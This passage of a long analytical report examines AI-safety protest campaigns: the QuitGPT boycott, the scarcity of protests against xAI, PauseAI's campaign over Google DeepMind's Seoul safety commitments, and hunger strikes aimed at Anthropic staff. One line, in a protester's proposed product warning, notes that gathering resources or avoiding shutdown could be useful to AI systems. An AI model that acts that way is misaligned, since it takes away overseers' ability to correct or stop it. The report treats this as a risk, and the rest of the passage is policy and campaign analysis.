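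YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* comes closer to testing the boycott's effect because it followed the same people from the end of 2025 to the end of June 2026. Of those who had been paying only for ChatGPT, 80.4% were still subscribed to it at the end, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. That gap is fewer than 200 additional cancellations in a panel of about 43,000. People who pay for two chatbots are also likely to be heavy users who shop around, so the boycott may not explain the gap. The comparison also can't identify anyone who first subscribed to Claude during the boycott.

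Economists disagree about how much these products take customers from one another. Egan and colleagues found that consumers treat them as increasingly close substitutes and switch more around major model releases. A study of app-store data, summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that big launches tended to enlarge the whole market, with little sign of one leading app taking users from another. Both could be right, because that study covered apps up to December 2025, while Egan and colleagues covered paid subscriptions through April 2026. If launches move customers as readily as scandals do, OpenAI might win back many of the boycotters with its next good model.

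To show that QuitGPT itself made people switch, a researcher would need to follow individual users across companies and compare those who had heard of the boycott with similar people who hadn't. The existing figures support only the weaker claim that switching is easy, many people tried Claude in the same week as the boycott, and the total effect on OpenAI's business was small.

Whether the movement counts as a success depends on what the campaigner wants. A campaigner who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are better can welcome even a few extra customers for it, but one who wants all frontier development to stop has helped to pay for some of it, because subscribers who switch fund Anthropic's next model. QuitGPT's supporters were mostly angry about Trump and the military, and even on those grounds the choice was less obvious than it looked. A commenter on the forum post about Bregman's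 argument pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the government use its systems for missile and cyber defence.

### Why xAI gets so few protests

No safety group has made xAI the centre of a sustained campaign, although its F in the Future of Life Institute's index should make it the obvious target. Stop the AI Race included xAI in the march of March 2026, but the July march went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*.

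A small group had protested outside SpaceXAI's Palo Alto offices every Monday for four months when Liu and Lindberg (2026) covered it for a high school newspaper in *"SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go" Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*. The protesters objected to Elon Musk's political donations, his connections with Jeffrey Epstein, cuts in foreign aid, and the sexual images that people had made with Grok. Several wanted higher taxes on billionaires. Liu and Lindberg recorded no complaints about losing control of advanced AI.

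One explanation for the shortage of safety protests against xAI is that it has no reputation for safety to lose. That fits the research on boycotts, in which companies were more likely to concede if their reputation had recently fallen. Customers also seem not to have punished xAI much for its safety record, if they knew about it. According to Alberto's figures, Grok's share of US chatbot app use rose from 1.6% to 15.2% over roughly the year to January 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. But a company can also lose other kinds of reputation. The images made with Grok were a national news story, and parents or advertisers may care about them even if they have no opinion about safety frameworks.

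Another explanation is that xAI has few staff who would sympathise. It has no visible safety team, so a protester hoping to start an argument inside the company would have fewer obvious allies. This is a good reason for groups that appeal to employees to target other companies. It is weaker as a general explanation, because protests meant to influence legislators or customers don't depend on staff. The engineers may also be worried even without a safety team, and nobody seems to have asked them.

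Musk's resistance to pressure is probably a larger obstacle. Baron describes a firm that no available campaign can move, and a company comes close to that if its owner doesn't mind bad publicity and has enough control to ignore people who do. The Monday protesters think they have had some effect. One told Liu and Lindberg that the company put up hedges only on protest days and recorded the protesters with cameras. If so, managers noticed the protests and decided to block the view. Musk supported California's SB 1047, so he may be more open to a law that also binds xAI's competitors than to a demand that xAI change alone.

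Campaigners may also expect little news coverage from criticising xAI again. King's work on boycotts gives this some support, since newspapers followed up more often when the target was an admired company. National and local reporters attended the protest against Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut, while the best account of the Palo Alto protests comes from two students. But the Anthropic protest was larger and coincided with a huge financial story, so the comparison isn't fair. A well-attended protest at xAI on the day of a new scandal might get plenty of coverage, but the safety groups have not tried it.

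Location may matter as much as any of these explanations. xAI's Palo Alto headquarters is about 30 miles from downtown San Francisco and has no sign outside, and one protester doubted that anybody had realised it was xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic offices are close enough together to visit on foot in one afternoon. A group with a few hundred supporters in the city will tend to choose the companies they can walk to.

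### The case for targeting the worst

The best argument for targeting the company seen as worst is that a campaign can demand something limited that rivals have shown to be practical, and can do some good even if it fails. Customers who leave xAI for almost any other large American company move to one with a better safety grade. If xAI conceded, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose part of their excuse that a more reckless company is close behind. Campaigners would also avoid teaching chief executives that speaking about the risks attracts protest.

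The record so far gives this argument only modest support. Cognition was a laggard facing a demand that would have been easy to meet, and it apparently did not meet it. OpenAI faced blockades over a demand it could never have accepted, so its refusal is weak evidence about smaller demands. QuitGPT showed that a boycott can attract many people when there is a rival to switch to, but people joined because of the Pentagon deal and Brockman's donation, and OpenAI could have addressed both complaints without running any more safety tests.

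Customers may also leave for a worse company. In the year that ChatGPT's share of US app use fell by nearly 24 percentage points, Gemini and Grok together gained about 24 points, with Grok gaining more. These are shares of a growing market, so they don't prove that ChatGPT's former users went to Grok, but they suggest that people choosing a chatbot for themselves pay little attention to safety grades. A boycott of OpenAI could help xAI if it doesn't name an alternative, and if it names Claude, it is in effect advertising for Anthropic.

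There is almost no evidence on whether protest would work against xAI, because nobody has run the campaign that the argument recommends. A picket is unlikely to sway Musk, so a public agency or university that uses Grok would be a more promising place to start than xAI's office on Page Mill Road.

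## Protests at Google DeepMind over a broken promise

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI rallied outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand that Google keep a promise it had already made, which the company could easily have done. PauseAI still wanted a halt to frontier AI development in the long run.

### What Google had promised

On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI among them.

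The Seoul commitments are voluntary. Each company agrees to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risks below them. The dispute with Google concerned more routine passages about testing and disclosure. The table summarises those passages from the full text held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

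| Passage | What the company undertakes | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider results from outside evaluators and its home government | Outside results only "as appropriate" |
| Paragraph VII | Be open with the public about how it carries out the commitments | Not where this would increase risk or give away too much commercial information |
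| Paragraph VIII | Explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | "If at all" |
| List of best practices | "Publicly report" what models can and cannot do | None, but no deadline either |

None of these passages sets a deadline for giving the public a report after a release. It is also unclear which government counts as Google's home government, because the text defines this by the location of a company's headquarters, and Google is based in California while Google DeepMind is based in London.

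### A release without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins" on industry tests. It published no safety report with the model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its most powerful new public models.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told a reporter on 3 April that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a report when the model became a full product. But TIME magazine noted that days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

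Fortune then asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had been involved. Google did not answer, though it said it had tested the model before release. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a model card, a document describing a model and its testing. The card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The added pages mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

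PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reviews these dates and concludes that Google broke paragraph I in spirit and paragraph VIII explicitly. The paragraph VIII charge is stronger, because Google had promised to explain any government involvement and then declined to when a reporter asked. On paragraph I, Google could answer that it did its own tests in time and that the text required outside results only "as appropriate".

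PauseAI was less careful with the wording in its invitation to the protest, where it wrote that Google had pledged to test models with independent evaluators before release and left out the qualification. The account on PauseAI's website includes it. Campaigners who accuse a company of breaking its word need to quote the promise accurately, since the company will check.

The invitation page showed 100 sign-ups, and PauseAI called the rally its biggest yet. Joseph Miller, who directs the British group, writes in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that until about then its largest protest in Britain had drawn fewer than 50 people.

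### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI volunteers also emailed their representatives, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. Only 14 of them sit in the House of Commons, while 22 sit in the House of Lords, including a former defence secretary and two bishops, and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from more than ten parties, so Google could not easily dismiss the letter as an attack by one party.

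The letter repeated the rally's three demands and contained no request for Google to slow down. The demands were that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for releasing future safety reports, and say for each model which government agencies and outside groups tested it and when.

In April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

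Google gave TIME a fuller answer, naming three of its outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and saying that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. This supplied much of the explanation that paragraph VIII called for, five months late. It also strengthened the complaint under paragraph I, because a government institute that receives a model after release cannot inform the decision to release it.

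### The argument over the letter

Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the letter. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety practices closely, made three objections in an online post.

Stein-Perlman thought it good for companies to share information about what their models can do, but objected first that public release is a bad time to require it, partly because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. The second objection was that Google might not have broken a commitment, because neither its promise to "publicly report" capabilities nor the White House pledge set a date. Stein-Perlman allowed that Google might have broken the promise to assess risks before deployment, depending on the facts and on what "assess" means. The third objection was that other companies were much worse. Google was at worst third-best at publishing test results, and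 Meta and xAI were far behind it.

A defender of the letter answered the second objection by citing PauseAI's background document, which lists separate charges under paragraphs I and VIII, and Google's admission about AISI. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google DeepMind had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that these particular commitments perhaps did not matter much.

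Another reader argued that people naturally understand a promise to report on a model as a promise to do so in time to be useful, and that a company shouldn't encourage that reading and then fall back on the literal one. The response was that this was right, and that if Google wanted more time, it should have said so, for example by promising a report within two months of release, or tests of its most powerful model every four months.

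The replies only partly answered the first objection. One was that openness about public releases is better than none, and that protesters had leverage there because Google had promised it. If nobody held Google to its promise, other companies would learn that they could ignore theirs. But one participant still preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a deadline on release day could make companies rush their tests and force safety staff to work on the wrong things. A supporter of the letter then said that the month's delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had used no outside testers.

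The evidence does not fully support that last inference. Google said when AISI received the model but not when the other three testers did, and they may have had it earlier.

Nobody in the exchange disputed that Meta and xAI were worse. The defender of the letter gave two reasons for targeting Google DeepMind anyway. First, Google DeepMind is the only frontier company with its headquarters in Britain, and British politicians had signed the letter. Second, Meta and xAI already had bad reputations for safety, whereas Google DeepMind's was fairly good and most people had not heard about the breach. The reader who had objected to the literal reading suggested a third reason, that Google's models were more advanced.

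Miller gave TIME a simpler reason, that Google DeepMind was nearby. This makes sense for a British group, since a British minister might summon Hassabis but is much less likely to influence Musk. The argument about reputation is also reasonable, because people learn something new when they hear that a company with a good name has broken a promise. King's boycott research found a similar advantage in targeting admired companies, which newspapers covered more.

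The argument about leverage explains the choice of Google less well, because Meta, xAI and OpenAI had signed the same document and a campaigner could have written nearly the same letter to any of them. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, also came 22 days late.

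### What a written promise is worth to a campaigner

In 2023, Johnston had worried that campaigners had no precise standard to demand. Google's written promise solved that problem because the company had agreed to the standard itself. Protesters only had to show what Google had signed and what it had then done, without persuading anyone that AI could cause human extinction or even that safety testing works. This is probably how they got signatures from politicians who would never have signed a call for a pause.

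The demand was also easy to meet. Google had already run tests and written up the results, so publishing them earlier and naming the testers would have been a very small concession compared with a pause. If companies concede when holding out would hurt them more than giving way, a few hundred emails and a hundred protesters might be enough to win this campaign.

Google's next major release gives some reason to think they did. Techzine reported that AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched in November 2025. A detailed safety report was available on launch day, since The Stack linked to it in its article on the launch. Miller notes that this came a couple of months after the letter, but does not claim to have proved a connection.

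There are other explanations. Doshi had said in April that reports would come with full product launches, and Google made Gemini 3 generally available on its first day, so its own rule required a report. Google could also have changed its practice because of the bad press in April, before PauseAI had organised anything. But the rule does not explain why AISI got early access, the change that best matches the complaint.

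Google only partly met the demand to name its testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outside groups found when they tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, but calls them only "third party evaluator(s)". They tested an earlier version that Google considered similar to the final one. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that there was no good reason to withhold the names. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3, but did not say who had tested for what.

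Google made some progress on the demand for a clear definition of deployment. It explains in the same safety report that it runs its warning tests for a new frontier model's "first external deployment", which seems to cover an experimental release to the public. But this rule covers when Google tests, and the protesters had also asked for a timetable for publishing.

Outsiders can check some of the Seoul promises much more easily than others. They can see for themselves whether a company has published a report, but they rely on the company or the government to tell them whether a government institute had a model before its release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question from January 2026, based on the premise that AISI had early access to Gemini 3, about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided the same access to their models. The minister,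 Kanishka Narayan, declined to say which models AISI had been given, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Campaigners therefore cannot tell whether Google's change spread to its rivals.

### Whether holding companies to promises discourages them

If campaigners protest only against companies that break promises, they reward companies for making none. DeepSeek, for example, was not among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, so if it released a model without a safety report, PauseAI would have no commitment to cite.

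The strength of the effect should depend on whether the company expects to keep its word. Suppose, with invented figures, that signing a pledge gains a company 1 unit of goodwill and that a public row over breaking it would lose it 5. A company that sees a 10% chance of a row expects to lose 0.5 and still gains by signing, while one that sees a 40% chance expects to lose 2 and does better not to sign. So the threat of protest mainly deters companies that doubt they will comply. Deterring them still has a downside for campaigners, who can make use of even an insincere promise. And if campaigners make accusations over ambiguous wording, companies that do intend to comply will also see more risk in signing.

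There is little sign so far that the campaign against Google made companies promise less. Google did not withdraw from the Seoul commitments. It revised its safety framework in September 2025 and again in April 2026, and in December it expanded its partnership with AISI. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that several companies have weakened their promises to pause, but Anthropic blamed competition for weakening its own. However, a company might not admit that protesters had deterred it, and nobody can count the promises that companies decided not to make.

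Protests over broken promises may be more likely to lead companies to make vaguer promises than fewer. Google DeepMind now says it involves outside parties in its safety approach "where required or appropriate", and it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise. But companies were hedging before anyone protested about Gemini, so PauseAI can't be blamed for the wording. The Seoul text used "as appropriate" in 2024, and Meta's framework of early 2025 included a qualification about what was "commercially practicable".

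xAI's experience suggests another lesson that companies could draw. It signed the Seoul commitments, published no report on Grok 4, and got no letter from 60 parliamentarians. Signing did not by itself bring protesters to its door. Google DeepMind had also kept a fairly good name and an office within reach of a large PauseAI group.

Campaigners could reduce the unfairness by sending the same three demands to every signatory and asking the other companies to sign. A law would go further, because it would bind companies whether or not they had promised anything. Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for "real regulation". The British government had delayed its plans for AI legislation that February, despite an election pledge by Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, to require companies to share their safety tests. That December, several of the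 MPs who signed the letter spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. If the letter was mainly useful for recruiting MPs, it mattered less whether Google was the worst offender.

### Asking Hassabis for a new promise

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside the same London office, while Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike at Anthropic. Landes writes in *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind* that Trazzi wanted the company's leadership to commit publicly to stop releasing new models if the other laboratories did the same. He did not ask Google to keep an old promise.

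Hassabis was a sensible person to ask. He runs the laboratory and had warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it would have been awkward for him to say he would keep going even if everyone else stopped. A conditional promise would also have required little of Google at first. These reasons had little to do with how Google had handled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A promise to stop releasing models would have left Google free to keep building more powerful ones for its own use, which is where Stein-Perlman thought most of the risk lay. By March 2026, Trazzi's group was asking companies to stop building more powerful models, a demand that also covers internal use but is much harder for outsiders to check.

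Hassabis's remark at Davos about a conditional pause came about four months after the strike began, though it is unclear whether the strike influenced it. The remark was much harder for campaigners to hold Google to than the Seoul commitments, because it did not define the conditions. Google could continue building models without Hassabis clearly breaking his word.

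## Protests at Anthropic and the hope of moving its staff

Trazzi held his hunger strike in London partly to support Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, who had begun one outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street in San Francisco on 1 September 2025. Reichstadter took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), and he continued for 30 days. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. In a public statement, he called on the company's directors and employees to stop their work and do everything they could to end the AI race.

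Reichstadter objected to the whole industry. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he said, as quoted by Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. That objection doesn't explain why he chose Anthropic in particular. Trazzi gave a fuller argument in an online comment he posted a few hours before starting his own strike. He accepted that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, it would make more sense to protest at the most reckless one, but he gave five reasons why Anthropic might be the better choice.

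### Trazzi's five reasons

Trazzi first pointed to Stop AI's history at OpenAI, where he said its members had chained themselves up and got into trouble. He expected OpenAI to remove a hunger striker sooner than Anthropic would. Members had indeed got into trouble, and KQED reported that they already faced charges before they chained the doors in February 2025. If the judge's order to stay away from OpenAI was in force by September, Reichstadter would have risked arrest just by sitting down there. But most campaigners don't share this reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI, and it may no longer hold for Reichstadter, since police arrested him at Anthropic's doors in November 2026.

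The second reason was the staff. Trazzi wrote that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more arguments inside than at a company whose staff cared less. He thought the arguments would be fiercest if security threw Reichstadter out. That never happened, and Reichstadter stayed for a month. There seems to be no public account of what employees said to one another while he was there.

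Third, Amodei had said on a podcast that he had done more than any other laboratory chief to be public about the risks, and Trazzi thought he would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike. Amodei could avoid looking inconsistent by doing nothing, but his public statements still gave journalists a story. Pho's article about the protest on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut opened by contrasting the company's warnings about the end of the world with the money it was making.

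Trazzi also thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's. The San Francisco Standard reported after two weeks that Reichstadter had asked Amodei for a meeting and had received no public response. If they ever met, neither seems to have said so. Trazzi's comparison could still be correct, because even a much better chance, such as 10% rather than 1%, would usually not lead to a meeting.

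Trazzi was most accurate about his last reason, imitation. He predicted that one strike would probably lead to others, and within hours he helped make that true by protesting outside Google DeepMind, where a man who had flown in from Amsterdam joined him. His demand outlasted the strike. When organisers announced the march of March 2026, they said a conditional pause had been "the main ask" of the Google DeepMind protest, as SFist (2026) reported. But none of this depended on the first strike being at Anthropic, since a hunger strike at OpenAI might have inspired Trazzi just as well.

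Of the five, only the employees and the chief executive's public warnings give a general reason to prefer Anthropic as a target. Amodei issued such warnings and still ignored a protester, so much of the case for Anthropic depends on its staff.

### The day the shares began trading

Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, wrote that organisers had planned the rally of 19 November 2026 only a couple of days in advance. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the listing guaranteed that reporters would be writing about the company on the day of the rally. These facts probably explain the choice of target better than any comparison of Anthropic with its rivals. There was no comparable occasion to protest at OpenAI that week.

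More than 100 people came and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke. By early afternoon most of the crowd had left and members of Stop AI were blocking the lobby doors. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant told Pho that officers would give the four tickets and court dates and let them go.

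Tadepalli thought the protest was promising but far too friendly to Anthropic. Some signs had expected messages such as "regulate AI now", but others made sense only to insiders. One sign, "What did METR see?", referred to the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. Another, addressed to the company, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker ended with "shut it down!" to a cheer, then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli wrote that all of this would look like a family squabble to a reporter.

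The friendliness reflected how the protesters felt. Tadepalli quotes one of them, Hu, from Michel Justen's account of the day: "It's conflicting because we actually like these people."

Tadepalli is probably right about how this looks to the public, but a protest aimed at staff has a different audience. An engineer who reads "You said you wouldn't push the frontier" can take the complaint to a manager that afternoon. A demand to shut the company down gives the same engineer little to act on and may make them stop listening. But the rally's organisers also wanted a law, and voters and legislators don't know what METR is. The organisers would have done better to decide beforehand which audience mattered more, or to hold two events. The date suited the public better than it suited employees, whose shares acquired a market price that day.

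### Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building four days later. Davis reported that Callender had demonstrated at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

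Callender promised to stop if any one of eight conditions was met. The table groups the conditions by who could meet them, using TechSpot's descriptions.

| Who could bring it about | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A warning on every product, headed "AI might kill everyone" |
| Anthropic | A halt to all its AI research, development and training, with at least 80% of its cash and revenue going to lobbying for a treaty |
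| Governments | Ratification of a treaty that halts AI research, development and training |
| California or the federal government | Use of executive powers to halt RSI in the United States |
| Callender | A decision that some other work, such as improving human cognition, is a better use of time |
| Any researcher | A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions |
| Nobody in particular | A collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours |
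| Nobody in particular | Callender's health falling past limits set in advance |

Anthropic controls only the first two, and it would never accept the second. The warning is a serious demand. It would explain why gathering resources or avoiding being switched off might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, and how long researchers have discussed human extinction. It would also point users to the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic has already warned investors of existential risk in its listing paperwork, so Callender is asking it to tell its customers something similar. The warning might cost it some sales, but far less than a halt to training would.

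Employees could also support a warning label without asking the company to give up its work. If sympathetic staff have any leverage over Anthropic, they should be able to win a demand this small. If many of them asked for a label and the company still refused, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory than a refusal to stop training models.

Reports disagree about what would send Callender to OpenAI next. TechSpot wrote that Callender would take the same demand there if Anthropic put up the warning. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, had Callender going there if Anthropic refused. If TechSpot is right, Anthropic can end the protest by agreeing and see its main rival face the same demand, which is a good offer by the standards of Baron and Diermeier's model. If InternetUA is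 right, Anthropic can get rid of the protest by waiting.

### Evidence that staff can move a company

Frontier AI companies depend on a fairly small number of people who know how to build the models. Those people can refuse work, resign, or complain in ways that managers have to answer, which protesters outside the building cannot. A protest can use this power only if it reaches employees and makes some of them more willing to act, and managers then give in to them. Most of the available evidence concerns only whether managers give in.

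Managers sometimes give way to pressure from staff. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, although the contract was only a small part of its business.

The usual example of staff influence at Anthropic is the company's move to cautious support for California's SB 1047. Trazzi, an outsider, wrote that he believed the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, a large investor, and from safety-conscious employees. But legislators had also amended the bill in the meantime, partly along the lines Anthropic had asked for. Staff may have helped bring about the shift, or the company may simply have got much of what it wanted. Even on Trazzi's account, the employees acted over a bill that was already before the legislature,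 and they didn't need a protest at the office to learn about it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is the most striking case of dissent at Anthropic. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the researchers doing it, though he did not call it fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

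Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). No protest at any AI company has come close. Four days after he resigned, the leaders of all four main companies endorsed a slower pace. The timing suggests that he may have had some influence, but it is weak evidence, because a great deal else was happening in AI that week and some of the leaders had said similar things before.

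Coxon's case is weak evidence for protest, though. He said he left because of the race between the companies, and by then a year had passed since Reichstadter's strike. He joined the protesters at Anthropic ten weeks after leaving. He was therefore worried before he joined the protests, whereas the theory is that protests make employees worried. His case does show that Anthropic has worried employees, even in the teams that build the models, and that the public will listen to them.

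Staff at Google DeepMind have organised too. In 2024, about 200 of them signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google still went on to remove its pledge not to build AI for weapons. After that, in 2025, about 300 staff in London sought to join a trade union over similar concerns.

The hunger strike in London is the closest thing to direct evidence that a protest reached employees. Trazzi reported talking with two sympathetic Google DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. He later said the protest had received support from inside the company. A critic of the strike doubted that it had changed any minds. The critic said sympathy was to be expected because some Google DeepMind employees were already extremely pessimistic about AI, and questioned whether they would do anything differently at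 work.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI still made its own deal with the Pentagon, though Altman might have cared less about defending its limits if his staff had been silent.

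The letter suggests a better theory of what a protest could do, in which opinion at Anthropic may not need to change much. If many employees already want a slower pace but each thinks the others are content, an event that gets them talking could matter a lot without persuading anyone. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, may have done some of this already. But Anthropic co-founders also signed it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. An employee who signed was agreeing with some of the bosses, so the signatures don't show how many staff would be willing to oppose the bosses.

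### Why worried staff may not help

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power staff can have. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

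No other campaign by AI company staff has won as much as quickly as this letter, which ended the most serious attempt by a board to restrain a frontier company's chief executive. It would be unfair to read the letter as a vote against safety, because the board had barely explained itself, some signatories worked on safety, and the company looked as though it might collapse. But anyone hoping to mobilise a company's staff should consider that they might defend the company instead.

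OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want stability, since they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Anthropic's staff now have a similar interest. Pho wrote that the debut had produced "a whole new crop of paper millionaires". Suppose again that half of the company's value depends on models it has yet to build. An employee with $2 million in shares who persuaded managers to stop training such models would then lose $1 million.

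Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, meaning before he had worked there long enough to own them, and that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. Leaving two months before he would have owned shares made him more believable, and it also shows what the decision costs. Most people in his position would at least have waited the two months.

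The effect of shareholdings could weaken with time. An employee who has sold enough shares to retire no longer needs the job, and so can more easily argue with the boss or leave. How soon this happens depends largely on when staff are allowed to sell, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* suggests that the rules may be unusual. Staff might be more receptive to a campaign a year after the listing than on the day itself.

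A harder problem is that many Anthropic employees already believe what the protesters want to tell them. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger holds one of the company's most senior safety jobs, leading alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

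Telling someone like Hubinger that AI is dangerous will achieve nothing. He and the protesters presumably disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger. Staff who answer critics usually say it does, repeating their executives' argument about less careful rivals and adding that it is better to have worried people involved. Calling the work reckless invites this reply, and an employee who has given it in public may find it harder to change course later. To get further, protesters would have to argue, despite the limited space on a sign, about whether Anthropic's presence has slowed anyone down.

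A protest can persuade some staff and still lower the share who want their company to pause, if enough of those who want a pause resign. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable cases since 2023 of staff resigning over safety or issuing mass statements, and Coxon said that he was leaving the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in a department of 200 want a pause. A protest persuades ten more, but it also leads 15 of the 50 to resign. Now 35 of the remaining 185 want a pause, or 19%, down from 20%. If the company fills the vacancies with people who don't want a pause, the share falls to 17.5%.

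That calculation leaves out what the 15 do next. One of them might resign and draw as much attention as Coxon did, and a resignation that reaches 115 million people could be worth more than 15 sceptics who stay and keep quiet, though most resignations get far less attention. Protesters who want influence inside the company should probably ask sympathetic employees to stay and press for something specific, and those who want publicity should ask them to resign publicly. If protesters tell staff only that they should be ashamed of their jobs, each employee will respond in whichever way is easier.

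### How anyone could tell

Callender said that several Anthropic employees had stopped to talk and were sympathetic. According to InternetUA, Callender also met sympathetic people who seemed to be from a16z, an investment firm that backs fast AI development. People are generally kind to someone who hasn't eaten for days, and if even AI investors sound supportive, an engineer's support is poor evidence of a change of mind.

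A rough calculation shows that sympathetic conversations with staff are poor evidence that a protest is shifting opinion inside the company. Suppose a campaigner starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is. The chance of such conversations is perhaps 90% if the protest is working and 80% if it isn't, so hearing about them should raise the campaigner's estimate only to about 11%. An internal petition that cited the protest would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of seeing one is 20% when the protest is working and 1% when it isn't, the estimate should rise from 10% to 69%. The exact figures are guesses, but campaigners should clearly look for things that would seldom happen unless the protest were working.

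The best evidence would be an anonymous survey of Anthropic staff before and after a protest, comparing employees in San Francisco, who walk past the protesters, with those in other offices. If support for a conditional pause rose from 40% to 50% in San Francisco and from 40% to 47% elsewhere, three points of the rise would be attributed to the protest and the other seven to the news. A three-point effect would be hard to detect, because even with 1,000 replies from different people in each of the four polls, the margin of error would be about six points. Surveying the same people both times would reduce it. Staff elsewhere would also see the protest online, so the comparison would miss any effect it had on everyone.

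The survey should also ask employees what they think their colleagues believe, and whether they would sign a petition or turn down an assignment. Their answers could change a good deal even if their opinions about AI did not. Only the company could easily run such a survey, and it has little reason to publish the results. An outside evaluator with access to staff, as METR had in the autumn of 2026, could ask a few of the questions.

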